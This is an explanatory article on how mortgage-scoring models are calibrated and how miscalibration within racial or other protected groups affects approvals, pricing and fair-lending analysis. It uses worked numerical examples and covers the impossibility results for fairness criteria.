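# Calibration of mortgage-approval models and fair lending

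## How mortgage applications are scored and what calibration means

A mortgage-scoring model is a statistical formula that estimates how likely an applicant is to default, or fall seriously behind, on a home loan. US lenders, and the companies that buy loans from them, use these estimates to decide who gets a mortgage and what it costs. A model is calibrated when its estimates match what later happens. For example, about 5% of the applicants with an estimated 5% chance of default go on to default.

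A model's predicted default rates can match the actual rates for borrowers overall but not for one group of them. Suppose a model predicts a 5% default rate for a group of women, but only 4% of them default. The lender will charge some of these women for risk they do not pose and deny loans to others. If the model instead underestimates the group's risk, the lender takes on risk without charging for it, and more of the borrowers default than expected. Fair-lending law, which forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and certain other traits, bears on both these errors and the remedies for them.

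### From credit report to decision

Suppose an applicant earns $6,000 a month and wants to buy a $250,000 house with $50,000 down. The lender starts with the applicant's credit reports from the three national bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion), which keep records of borrowing and repayment. A scoring formula turns each report into a credit score, usually a number between 300 and 850, with higher numbers for safer borrowers. If the three scores differ, the lender normally uses the middle one.

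Two ratios describe the loan itself. The loan-to-value ratio is the loan divided by the value of the house, here $200,000 divided by $250,000, or 80%. The debt-to-income ratio is the applicant's monthly debt payments, including the new mortgage, divided by monthly income. If the house will cost $1,600 a month and the applicant already pays $500 on a car and student loans, the ratio is $2,100 divided by $6,000, or 35%.

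The lender then submits the file to an automated underwriting system, software that recommends whether the application meets the standards of the loan's eventual buyer or insurer. The largest buyers are Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, and Fannie Mae's system is Desktop Underwriter (DU). Fannie Mae's *Risk Factors Evaluated by DU* (2025) lists factors including late payments and how long ago they happened, credit card use, bankruptcies, recent applications for credit, both ratios, the type of property, and the savings left after closing. DU weighs the factors together, so a large down payment or ample savings can offset a weakness elsewhere, and a high debt-to-income ratio hurts an application most when combined with other high-risk factors. A record of paying rent can help some applicants, mainly those with little credit history or no mortgage on their credit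 report.

That list does not include the credit score. DU assesses credit risk with Fannie Mae's own models, which draw directly on the credit report, as Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates* explains. Borrowers still needed a score of at least 620 to reach that assessment until Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Updates* (2025) removed the minimum for DU files created on or after November 16, 2025.

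DU returns a report with a recommendation, a finding on whether Fannie Mae could buy the loan, and a list of steps for the lender to complete. According to Fannie Mae's *DU Underwriting Findings Report* (2022), the report's messages differ between files that receive "Approve" and files that receive "Refer with Caution". A loan that passes on credit risk but falls outside what Fannie Mae will buy through DU receives "Approve/Ineligible". The lender still makes the underwriting decision in that case, and must judge whether the reason for ineligibility adds risk. A lender can also underwrite a loan by hand. Fannie Mae's *Comprehensive Risk Assessment* (2025) describes this approach, in which the lender weighs the borrower's equity, credit history, savings and income, and their combined effect.

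The last step is setting the price. Fannie Mae charges lenders upfront fees that vary with the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio, and lenders generally pass them on through the interest rate. A single application can therefore depend on two different estimates of risk. DU's internal assessment strongly influences whether the loan goes through, while the bureau-based score helps set what the borrower pays. An error in either estimate can hurt an applicant even if the other is accurate.

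### The scores that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac accept

As of early December 2026, a lender may sell Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac a loan scored with either Classic FICO or VantageScore 4.0. For decades, Classic FICO was the only choice. In 2022, the two companies' regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), approved VantageScore 4.0, from a company jointly owned by the three credit bureaus, and FICO 10T, from the maker of Classic FICO. Both newer models use trended data, which show how a borrower's balances have changed over time, and both can include rent payments.

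Under FHFA's *Credit Scores* (2026), lenders choose a credit score model for each loan but must use the same model for every borrower on that loan. VantageScore 4.0 became available to all approved lenders on September 9, 2026. Fannie Mae's *VantageScore 4.0 Broad Lender Availability* (2026) requires VantageScore requests to go to all three credit bureaus and allows only Classic FICO for manual underwriting. Once (2026) reported in *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* that 37% of conventional applications in Desktop Underwriter (DU) already carried a VantageScore in September 2026.

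Lenders cannot yet deliver loans with FICO 10T. On November 24, 2026, FHFA scheduled a pilot for December 2027, a limited rollout for April 2028 and general use for September 2028. *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement* (Baynes, 2026) reports that Classic FICO would be retired at that last step. FHFA may change these target dates.

The same score can mean different things under two models. Desmond Smith, an executive at the lender United Wholesale Mortgage, described borrowers with a FICO score of, say, 642 whose VantageScore came back at 708, enough to save them thousands of dollars in fees. Once also quotes Ali Ault, a loan originator, on people with long credit files who score lower on VantageScore. These anecdotes from people in the trade don't show how common either gap is. On September 30, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac adjusted their upfront fees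 to align them across the two models.

### Default models and approval models

Researchers and lenders build two kinds of model from mortgage records. A default model is trained on repayment records to predict whether a borrower will default, while an approval model is trained on past lending decisions to predict whether a lender would approve an application. The two are easy to confuse because both use the same facts about an applicant.

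Models of approval and models of default need different data. In *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues (2025) started with HMDA data, the application records that lenders must report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975. After filtering, they had about 212 million applications from 2004 to 2023. Each record included the applicant's race and the lender's decision, which is enough for an approval model, but none showed repayment. To study default, they had to match approved loans to McDash, a commercial database of monthly payment records that lacks the borrower's race. The match left them with about 39 million loans.

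A mortgage-approval model predicts whether lenders will approve an application. It is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often lenders approve, so that, for example, they approve 80% of the applications it gives an 80% chance. The model can be calibrated even if lenders rejected applicants for bad reasons. Because it predicts lenders' decisions, its calibration doesn't show whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

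A default model's predictions can be checked only for people who were approved and took the loan, because nobody observes repayment on a loan that no lender made. This problem is known as selective labels. Checking the predictions also requires a definition of default. Elzayn and colleagues count a loan as defaulted if it is ever 90 or more days past due within 24 months of origination, which is also the outcome that the most widely used credit scores are built to predict. Even an accurate model of default over the whole life of a loan would look far too pessimistic against a two-year record, because that record leaves out later defaults.

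From here on, calibration refers to default models unless the text says otherwise.

### Calibration and ranking

Write *s* for the probability of default that a model assigns. The model is calibrated if, for every value of *s*,

P(default | score = *s*) = *s*.

If a model is calibrated, 2% of the borrowers with a predicted default risk of 2% default, and 10% of those with a predicted risk of 10% do. A FICO score or VantageScore is a number of points rather than a predicted default rate, so an analyst must attach a default rate to each level of the score before checking calibration in the same way.

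Few borrowers share exactly the same prediction, so analysts check calibration by grouping loans into bins. They sort loans with known outcomes by predicted risk and divide them into, say, ten bins. For each bin, they calculate the average predicted risk and the share of loans that defaulted. A calibration plot shows each bin as a point, with average predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the default rate on the vertical axis. A diagonal line marks where the two are equal. If a bin holds 1,000 loans with an average prediction of 5.1% and 63 of them default, its point is at 5.1% across and 6.3% up. That is above the diagonal, so the model underestimated the risk of those borrowers. Points below the diagonal mean the model overestimated risk.

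Some of that gap may be due to chance. With 1,000 loans and a true risk near 5%, chance typically moves the observed rate by about 0.7 percentage points in either direction. With 10,000 loans, it moves the rate by about 0.2 points. Wider bins reduce this noise but can hide errors that cancel out within a bin.

Lenders often judge a model by how well it ranks borrowers by risk, rather than by its calibration. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means the model gave every defaulter a higher predicted risk than every non-defaulter.

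A model can rank borrowers perfectly by risk and still be poorly calibrated, or vice versa. In the invented example below, two models score 3,000 borrowers who fall into three tiers of true risk.

| Borrowers | Defaults | Observed default rate | Model A predicts | Model B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 3% | 3% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 80 | 8% | 8% | 16% |

Both models rank the tiers correctly, and both have an AUC of 0.70, the highest possible using only a borrower's tier. Model A is calibrated. Model B predicts twice the actual risk for every borrower, so a lender who refused applicants with a predicted risk above 10% would turn away the whole bottom tier, whose actual risk is 8%. A model can be badly calibrated even with an AUC of 1. If it gave 11% to every borrower who went on to default and 10% to everyone else, it would rank them perfectly, but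 its probabilities would be far from the two groups' actual default rates of 100% and 0%.

FHFA calls the newer credit-scoring models more predictive of default than Classic FICO. A model can be more predictive because it ranks borrowers by risk more accurately, but that doesn't establish whether a given score carries the same risk for every group.

Calibration also depends on both the model and the population it scores. For example, lenders can currently choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore. If they obtain both scores and deliver each loan with the more favorable one, borrowers whose loans are delivered with a VantageScore of 700 will no longer be a cross-section of people with that score, because they will be the ones whose Classic FICO score was less favorable. Default rates at 700 could then drift from the historical rate even though the formula hasn't changed.

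### Calibration within groups

A model can also be calibrated if it predicts the same default risk for every borrower. In the loans that Elzayn and colleagues matched, from 2004 to 2021, 2.9% of borrowers defaulted, so a model that assigned 2.9% to everyone would satisfy the definition above exactly. It would still be wrong about every group they studied, because the observed default rates were 1.8% for Asian borrowers, 2.3% for White borrowers, 5.5% for Hispanic borrowers and 8.3% for Black borrowers.

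Calibration within groups rules this out. It requires that, for every score *s* and every group *g*,

P(default | score = *s*, group = *g*) = *s*.

Groups can meet the condition even if their overall default rates differ. A group with more high-risk borrowers will have more high predictions and more defaults, and its predicted and actual default rates can still match at every score. The gaps between those four default rates therefore do not show that any score in actual use is miscalibrated. Testing for that requires comparing borrowers from different groups who have the same score.

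Real models use far more information than the constant 2.9% prediction, but they can fail in the same way. Here is another invented example, with two groups and two levels of predicted risk.

| Predicted risk | Group A: defaults / borrowers | Group B: defaults / borrowers | Everyone: defaults / borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32 / 800 (4%) | 18 / 200 (9%) | 50 / 1,000 (5%) |
| 10% | 48 / 600 (8%) | 52 / 400 (13%) | 100 / 1,000 (10%) |

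The right-hand column shows perfect calibration for borrowers overall, so a calibration plot for all of them would put both points on the diagonal. But at both score levels, the model overestimates risk for group A and underestimates it for group B. At the 5% level, the true risk in group B is more than twice that in group A, yet a lender who relies on the score would treat the two groups alike.

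The arithmetic behind this is a weighted average. At any score,

P(default | *s*) = Σ P(*g* | *s*) × P(default | *s*, *g*),

where the sum runs over the groups and P(*g* | *s*) is the share of borrowers at that score who belong to group *g*. Overall calibration fixes only the total. In the first row the model overshoots by 1 point for 800 people and undershoots by 4 points for 200, and the errors cancel. The smaller group carries the larger error per person, which is the general pattern with two groups. White borrowers make up about 79% of the matched loans of Elzayn and colleagues, so a plot for everyone in data like theirs is mostly a plot for White borrowers. An auditor has to draw a separate curve for each group, and the curves for small groups will be the noisiest.

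### Protected groups and blind models

One can check calibration for any group of borrowers, such as nurses, but the groups that matter legally are those that US statutes protect. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress passed in 1974 and widened in 1976, covers race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and income from public assistance, among other grounds. The Fair Housing Act of 1968, as amended, also covers disability and families with children.

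Disparate treatment means treating an applicant differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) reports that US courts had interpreted the two statutes as prohibiting both. The rules on disparate impact changed in 2026 and are in litigation.

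Lenders have responded to these laws mainly by keeping protected traits out of their formulas. A model that excludes traits such as race and sex is called blind, and one that includes them is called aware. A blind model can still be miscalibrated within groups, meaning that for some groups, its predicted rates do not match the actual outcomes.

Coots and colleagues found a case of this in an audit of about 80,000 unsecured personal loans, not mortgages, from an online lending platform. The platform withheld its risk score, so they trained a model without race or gender on the same inputs and tested that instead. This model overestimated the risk of women and underestimated the risk of Black borrowers. Adding race and gender could correct both errors, but they concluded in 2025 that a lender who did so would violate fair-lending law.

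## How a miscalibrated score leads to unequal approvals and prices

An error in a predicted risk affects approvals and prices differently, and the lender is often not the one who pays for it.

### The break-even cut-off

Suppose a lender gains *g* if a borrower repays and loses *L* if the borrower defaults. If the probability of default is *p*, the lender's expected profit on the loan is

(1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *L*.

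*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models a bank's return in this way. The profit is zero when *p* equals *g*/(*g* + *L*), so the lender makes money when *p* is below that. This break-even cut-off depends only on the lender's potential gain and loss. A lender that cared only about profit would therefore apply the same cut-off to every group, even if one group had many more risky applicants than another.

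If a lender gains $6,000 when a loan is repaid and loses $94,000 when the borrower defaults, its cut-off is a 6% risk of default ($6,000 divided by the $100,000 sum of the gain and loss). Each percentage point of risk lowers the expected profit by $1,000. If the model predicts a 7% risk for an applicant whose true risk is 4%, the lender refuses a loan with an expected profit of $2,000. If the model predicts 5% for an applicant whose true risk is 8%, the lender approves the loan expecting to make $1,000, when it should expect to lose $2,000.

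If errors like these differ by group, a single cut-off allows a different level of true risk for each group. Suppose the model overstates risk by three percentage points for everyone in group A and understates it by three points for everyone in group B. A lender with a 6% cut-off will refuse members of group A whose true risk is above 3%, yet lend to members of group B with a true risk of up to 9%. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that a bank that underestimates a group's ability to repay approves fewer of that group's members than it would with accurate information.

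The lender is more likely to notice its mistake with group B. If it makes 1,000 loans with a true risk of 8% and a predicted risk of 5%, it will see about 80 defaults instead of the 50 it expected. If it refuses 1,000 applicants with a true risk of 4%, it gives up about $2 million but has no record that roughly 960 of them would have repaid. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) accounts for this missing information in one version of its lending model by assuming that a refused applicant costs the lender nothing.

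### What happens to refused applicants

An applicant who fails an automated check may still get a loan. Automated underwriting systems refer riskier applications to manual underwriting, which is slower and costs the lender more (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2026).

Manual underwriting can itself keep people from borrowing. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency that insures mortgages, used to require it for applicants with credit scores below 620 and debt-to-income ratios above 43%. In August 2016, the FHA began to let software approve them. *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets* (Gao, Yi and Zhang, 2024) estimates that the change increased the number of loans to low-score borrowers by 10.3%. The study found no sign that delinquency rose among borrowers with similar debt-to-income ratios, which suggests that the old rule had kept out many people who could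 repay. The increase was about 10% for White borrowers and 1% for Black borrowers.

The effects of a refusal can also outlast the problem that caused it. Laufer and Paciorek (2022), in *The Effects of Mortgage Credit Availability*, found that people whose credit scores fell below lenders' minimums borrowed much less for up to two years and had not caught up after four. An applicant whose risk the score overstates could therefore wait years for a loan that the lender should have approved.

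Some buyers who cannot get a mortgage use a land contract instead, paying the seller in installments and gaining legal ownership only after the last payment. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2026) warns that these contracts often carry high interest rates and that in some states a buyer who falls behind can lose the home within weeks, along with any equity. Land contracts finance only about 0.4% of US home sales, though many go unrecorded. Buyers also use them for reasons unrelated to credit, such as when the house doesn't qualify for a mortgage.

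### Approval errors and pricing errors

With a fixed cut-off, an error changes the decision only if it moves the applicant across the line, but under risk-based pricing, where riskier borrowers pay more, an error of any size can change the price. The table below shows both effects for four invented applicants. To break even, the lender would need a gain of *L* × *p*/(1 − *p*) from each borrower who repays. The last two columns give this break-even charge, first for the true risk and then for the predicted risk, with the loss on default still at $94,000.

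| True risk | Predicted risk | Decision at a 6% cut-off | Charge for true risk | Charge for predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | Approve | $900 | $1,900 |
| 4% | 7% | Refuse (wrongly) | $3,900 | $7,100 |
| 8% | 5% | Approve (wrongly) | $8,200 | $4,900 |
| 12% | 9% | Refuse | $12,800 | $9,300 |

The cut-off gives the right decision for the applicants at 1% and 12%, even though their predicted risks are wrong. If the lender instead approved everyone and priced by risk, all four would pay the wrong amount. Even the borrower at 1% would pay about twice what the loan warrants.

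In practice, lenders use the score for both approvals and pricing, and a pricing error can lead to a refusal. A higher interest rate raises the monthly payment and therefore the debt-to-income ratio, which can push an applicant over the limit.

The number of wrong decisions also depends on how many applicants are near the approval cutoff. In a small Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey that Pew cites, lenders turned down 14% of all mortgage applicants between 2013 and 2025, but 38% of those with scores from 620 to 679 and 65% of those below 620. Pew reports that 37.5% of Black mortgage borrowers had scores between 600 and 699, compared with 19.5% of all mortgage borrowers. An error of the same size in everyone's score could therefore change the decision for a larger share of Black applicants.

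In their audit of personal loans, Coots and colleagues estimated that switching from their miscalibrated blind model to the aware one would raise the approval rate for women by 1.5 percentage points and lower it for Black applicants by 3 points. Average annual interest costs would rise by 0.8 percentage points for Black borrowers and stay about the same for women.

The platform's profits supported the same conclusion. It earned about 9.1% a year on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men. It earned 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for the other racial and ethnic groups. Because the platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, accurate pricing should have made loans to men and to Black borrowers slightly more profitable than the rest. Comparing profits can reveal pricing errors, but it misses wrongful refusals because of selective labels.

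Refusals can also be unequal when a score is calibrated but imprecise. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) found that credit scores predict default less precisely for minority mortgage applicants, mainly because their credit reports contain less useful information. In their model of the mortgage market, making the scores equally precise across groups would cut the gap in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the added approvals for minority applicants would go to people who had been refused even though lending to them made economic sense. An auditor who finds wrongful refusals therefore has to work out whether miscalibration or imprecision caused them.

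### Who bears the loss

In the examples so far, the lender bears the whole loss from a default, which is true only if it keeps the loan and has no insurance. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought 33% of the home-purchase mortgages made from 2018 to 2024, and another 32% came through the FHA and other government loan programs. Pew's *Secondary Market Solutions Can Help Expand Small Mortgage Access* (2026) reports that the original lenders kept 33% of small mortgages and 20.6% of larger ones over the same years.

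Insurance lets a lender accept a higher risk of default. Suppose an insurer covers $70,000 of the $94,000 loss and the borrower pays the premium. The lender then risks $24,000, so its break-even cut-off rises from 6% to 20% ($6,000 divided by $30,000). A lender that sells its loans may risk even less. The insurer or buyer then sets the cut-off that matters, usually through an automated underwriting system such as Desktop Underwriter. Four such systems evaluated about 87% of US mortgages from 2018 to 2024, so a miscalibrated model in one of them could affect applicants at many lenders.

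Lenders still carry some risk after selling a loan. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac can require a lender to buy back a loan that didn't meet their standards, and lenders have faced large legal liabilities over badly underwritten FHA loans. Many lenders therefore add stricter rules, known as overlays. Patricia McCoy, a former federal mortgage regulator, suggested in a September 2026 Newsday article that companies that make loans mainly to resell them lack the capital to take on riskier borrowers. Such a lender may refuse an applicant whom the loan buyer's system would accept.

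If the model understates risk, the insurer or buyer collects too little to cover its losses and may spread the shortfall over other borrowers. Gao and colleagues calculated that the FHA could pay for the extra risk from its 2016 change by raising insurance premiums by about 0.02 percentage points. The increase is small, but safer borrowers would share the cost. Mortgage insurance pays the lender, so a borrower who defaults can still lose the house.

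### Whether understated risk is a benefit

When a model understates a borrower's risk, the borrower is more likely to get a loan and to pay less for it. Some of these borrowers will be better off and others will lose their homes, so people disagree about whether the error helps these borrowers.

Households have a break-even point, just as lenders do. If a default would hurt a family ten times as much as a successful loan would help it, the family gains on average from borrowing only when its risk of default is below 1/11, or about 9%. The applicant with a true risk of 8% therefore has reason to want the loan, even though the lender would lose money on it on average. A loan to an applicant at 12% would, on average, hurt both. Liu and colleagues assume that the lender's cut-off is the stricter of the two, because a bank can lose the amount it lent but earns only interest. But their model measures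 a borrower's gains and losses in credit-score points, which leaves out most of what a home means to a family.

The losses can be severe. *The Effect of Foreclosures on Homeowners, Tenants, and Landlords* (Diamond, Guren and Tan, 2020) examines foreclosure cases filed in Cook County, Illinois, from 2005 to 2012. The court assigned cases to judges at random, and some judges were more likely than others to approve a foreclosure, so comparing owners across judges separates the effects of foreclosure from those of the money troubles that led to it. Foreclosure made owners 45 percentage points less likely to own a home afterward and 20 percentage points more likely to go bankrupt, and it nearly tripled their divorce rate. These estimates apply to cases where the outcome depended on the judge, and the owners in those cases had more to lose than the average owner in foreclosure.

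Not every default ends in the loss of a home. Fewer than half of the foreclosure filings in Cook County led to a completed foreclosure, and lenders now offer struggling borrowers more help than they did then. The ten-to-one ratio above is only an illustration, and the true ratio will depend on how often people who miss payments lose their homes.

The evidence on the gains from owning a home is mixed. In *Identifying the Benefits from Homeownership*, Sodini, Van Nieuwerburgh and colleagues (2023) studied the privatization of municipal apartment buildings in Sweden, which gave only some tenants the chance to buy, more or less by luck. Owning made people wealthier and helped them keep their spending steady through hard times. But much of the benefit came from rising house prices, and these buyers were not people a lender had almost refused.

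In *Racial Disparities in Housing Returns*, Kermani and Wong (2026) found that Black and Hispanic homeowners in the United States earn lower returns on their homes than White homeowners because they more often lose them through foreclosures and other distressed sales. Homes that avoid such sales gain value at similar rates across these groups. In an earlier version of the paper, Kermani and Wong (2021) calculated that the gap in housing wealth at retirement would barely change if Black families bought their first homes at the same rate as White families, but would shrink by 37% if their returns were equal. They also attributed more than half of the growth in the racial gap in distressed sales around the Great Recession to the earlier expansion of credit. This finding is the closest these studies come to testing what happens when lenders take on more risk than they realize.

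Diamond and Diamond (2024), in *Racial Differences in the Total Rate of Return on Owner-Occupied Housing*, reached the opposite conclusion about average returns. They counted the rent that owners save by living in their own homes, and included homes that did not sell during the study. By that measure, Black and Hispanic owners earned higher average returns than White owners, though their returns were also more volatile. Both pairs of researchers found that owning is riskier for these groups.

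The same disagreement appears in the current debate over lending standards. Pew argues that standards became too strict after the 2008 crash. Lenders made 1.08 million home-purchase loans to borrowers with scores from 601 to 660 in 2000, but only 293,000 in 2024. Sheila Bair, who led the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation during the crash, told reporters that credit standards also exist "to protect homeowners" and that lenders don't help families by putting them in homes they can't afford.

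Even if Pew is right, understating risk is a poor way to widen access. A lender that knowingly accepts an 8% risk can set money aside for losses and plan to help borrowers who fall behind, while one that believes the risk is 5% has less reason to do either. Borrowers may not know the risk either. Kermani and Wong found survey evidence that minority homeowners were not fully aware of the higher risks they faced. Deliberately raising the cut-off would also open lending to applicants from every group, whereas a miscalibrated model favors whichever group's risk it understates.

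## What calibration does not guarantee

A lender whose scores are perfectly calibrated within each group can still refuse creditworthy applicants far more often in one group than in another. Calibration ensures that a 10% score corresponds to a 10% risk of default in every group. It does not control how many people in each group receive that score, or how much the lender learned about them before scoring them.

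In the invented example below, two groups of 1,000 people apply for loans. The model gives each person a score of 2% or 10%, and both scores are accurate in both groups. With the 6% break-even cut-off from the earlier example, the lender approves everyone at 2% and refuses everyone at 10%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 2%, approved | 750 | 250 |
| Score of 10%, refused | 250 | 750 |
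| Would default | 40 (4%) | 80 (8%) |
| Would repay | 960 (96%) | 920 (92%) |
| Would-be repayers refused | 225 of 960 (23%) | 675 of 920 (73%) |
| Would-be defaulters approved | 15 of 40 (38%) | 5 of 80 (6%) |

The lender treats any two applicants with the same risk alike. Yet it refuses 73% of the people in group B who would have repaid, about three times the share in group A. (Because of selective labels, a real lender could not fill in the last four rows.)

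### The impossibility results

This conflict became widely known through COMPAS, software that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica correctly reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have been rated high-risk. Defenders of the software replied, also correctly, that its scores were calibrated, since Black and White defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

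Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that such conflicts are almost unavoidable. In lending terms, a score can meet three conditions at once only if the groups have equal default rates or the model predicts every outcome perfectly. The conditions are calibration within groups, the same average score for would-be repayers in each group, and the same average score for would-be defaulters in each group.

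The proof takes a few lines. If a score is calibrated, the scores in each group add up to its number of defaults, which is 40 in group A and 80 in group B. Let *x* be the average score of repayers and *y* the average score of defaulters. If both averages were the same in the two groups, then

960*x* + 40*y* = 40 and 920*x* + 80*y* = 80.

The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which means a score of 0% for everyone who will repay and 100% for everyone who will default. If the default rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and other solutions would exist. In the example, repayers average 3.9% in group A and 7.9% in group B, while defaulters average 7% and 9.5%. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or default rates are nearly equal.

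Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. Translated to lending, the result uses four quantities for each group:

- *p* is the group's default rate.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of refused applicants who would default.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of would-be repayers whom the lender refuses.
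- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender approves.

They are linked by the equation

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

In the example, PPV is 10% in both groups, so the middle term is 9. The equation gives a false positive rate of (0.04/0.96) × 9 × 0.625, or 23%, for group A and (0.08/0.92) × 9 × 0.9375, or 73%, for group B. If PPV is the same in both groups but *p* differs, the groups cannot match on both error rates. Even if the lender refused the same share of would-be defaulters in each group, it would refuse about 2.1 times as large a share of repayers in group B as in group A.

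There is an exception, because a calibrated score that takes different values in each group need not produce equal PPVs. Suppose group B consisted of about 734 applicants with a 4.1% risk and 266 with an 18.8% risk. The group's default rate would still be 8%, and the score would still be calibrated. At the 6% cut-off, the lender would refuse 23% of repayers and approve 38% of defaulters in group B, exactly as in group A. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) worked out when calibrated scores with equal error rates exist. But a lender can't produce them at will. Here it would need information that identifies applicants with an 18.8% risk, and the original score never goes above 10%.

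Without such information, the options are worse. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) found in *On Fairness and Calibration* that calibration is compatible with equalizing only one type of error across groups, and that any method that achieves both is no better than randomizing some of an existing model's predictions.

### The accounting identity

The impossibility results establish that a calibrated model will usually have unequal errors, but not how unequal. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derived an equation for the total. It holds for any model that is calibrated for the whole population, including one that is miscalibrated within groups. For an outcome such as default, it is

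δ_B + δ_C = MSE × [P(*G* = 1 | *Y* = 1) − P(*G* = 1 | *Y* = 0)].

Here *Y* is 1 for people who default and 0 for people who repay, and *G* is 1 for members of group B and 0 for members of group A. The subscripts on the left stand for balance and calibration, not for groups.

- δ_C measures miscalibration within groups. At each score, take group B's default rate minus group A's, then add up these gaps using the weights described below.
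- δ_B measures error imbalance. Among repayers, take group B's average score minus group A's, do the same among defaulters, and add the two gaps with their weights.
- MSE, the mean squared error, is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome. It is smaller for a more accurate model.

Each gap's weight is the share of all applicants with that score or outcome, multiplied by the variance of *G* among them. The variance is greatest where the two groups are equally common and zero where only one is present, so gaps count most where there are many applicants from both groups.

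Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget". In the example, the MSE is 0.0548. Group B accounts for 67% of defaulters and 49% of repayers, a difference of about 0.177. Multiplying this by the MSE gives a budget of about 0.0097. Because the score is calibrated within groups, δ_C is zero and error imbalance makes up the whole budget. About 97% of the budget comes from the gap between the groups' repayers, who greatly outnumber defaulters.

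A lender that adjusts its model without changing its accuracy can therefore only exchange one kind of unfairness for another. For a given population, total unfairness falls only if the model becomes more accurate, and it rises if the model becomes less accurate. When Elzayn and Goldin tried several standard fairness methods on the COMPAS data, the methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another and also raised the total.

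Positive and negative gaps can cancel out in the equation, which is a weakness in a measure of fairness. A model that overstates group B's risk at some scores and understates it at others could have a δ_C near zero and still misjudge many people. The equation also does not establish which kind of unfairness is worse.

### Discrimination behind a calibrated score

Suppose the lender stops using individual information for group B and gives all 1,000 members the group's average risk, 8%. Since 80 of them would default, the score is still perfectly calibrated. But 8% is above the cut-off, so the lender now refuses the entire group, including the 250 people whose true risk is 2%. With the gains and losses used earlier, each of those 250 loans would have earned an expected $4,000, so the lender gives up $1 million in expected profit.

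Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, describe a bank that scores applicants only by zip code. If Black and White applicants in the same zip code default at similar rates, the score is calibrated for both groups. But if Black applicants mostly live in zip codes with higher default rates, the bank can use the score to refuse nearly all of them, however good their own finances are. This closely resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighborhoods. Corbett-Davies and Goel consider this discrimination because the bank gives up profit to avoid lending to creditworthy people.

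Averaging can also favor a group. If the lender gave everyone in group A that group's average risk of 4%, it would approve them all, including the 250 whose true risk is 10%. If it also gave everyone in group B that group's average, it would approve everyone in A and nobody in B, and its calibration plots would still show no error.

All of this can happen without bad intent. A designer may leave out a useful predictor, as Corbett-Davies and Goel point out, or the predictor may not exist for some applicants. Blattner and Nelson found that minority applicants' credit reports contain less useful information, which is a milder case of the same problem. An auditor can look for this problem by checking how well the score ranks borrowers within each group. The flat score of 8% in group B has an AUC of 0.5, no better than chance.

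### Inframarginality

Another check, the "outcome test" proposed by the economist Gary Becker, compares the default rates of approved borrowers. It has become one of the most popular ways to look for discrimination, according to *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024). The idea is that if a lender demands more of minority applicants, those it approves will default less often than other borrowers.

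This reasoning can fail even if the lender treats everyone alike. Suppose all approved borrowers have accurate scores of 2% or 4%. In group A, 80% of them are at 2% and 20% at 4%, while in group B the split is 20% and 80%. The default rates are then

- group A: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 4% = 2.4%
- group B: 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 4% = 3.6%.

Both groups faced the same cut-off, but the outcome test suggests that the lender was stricter with group A. This problem, called inframarginality, arises because discrimination concerns the marginal applicant, the riskiest one the lender will accept from each group, while an average also includes safer borrowers.

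The test can even point in the wrong direction. Suppose the lender accepts default risks of up to 5% from group A but only 4% from group B. If 10% of group A's approved borrowers have a 5% risk, another 10% have a 4% risk and the rest have a 2% risk, the group's default rate is 2.5%. Group B's is still 3.6%, so the lender appears to favor group B even though it holds that group to a stricter limit.

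Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, found that this happens in practice. They studied 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina, where the equivalent of a cut-off is how suspicious a driver must seem before the police search the car. Comparing groups' search success rates gave misleading results, so they developed a test that estimates each group's cut-off and spread of risks together.

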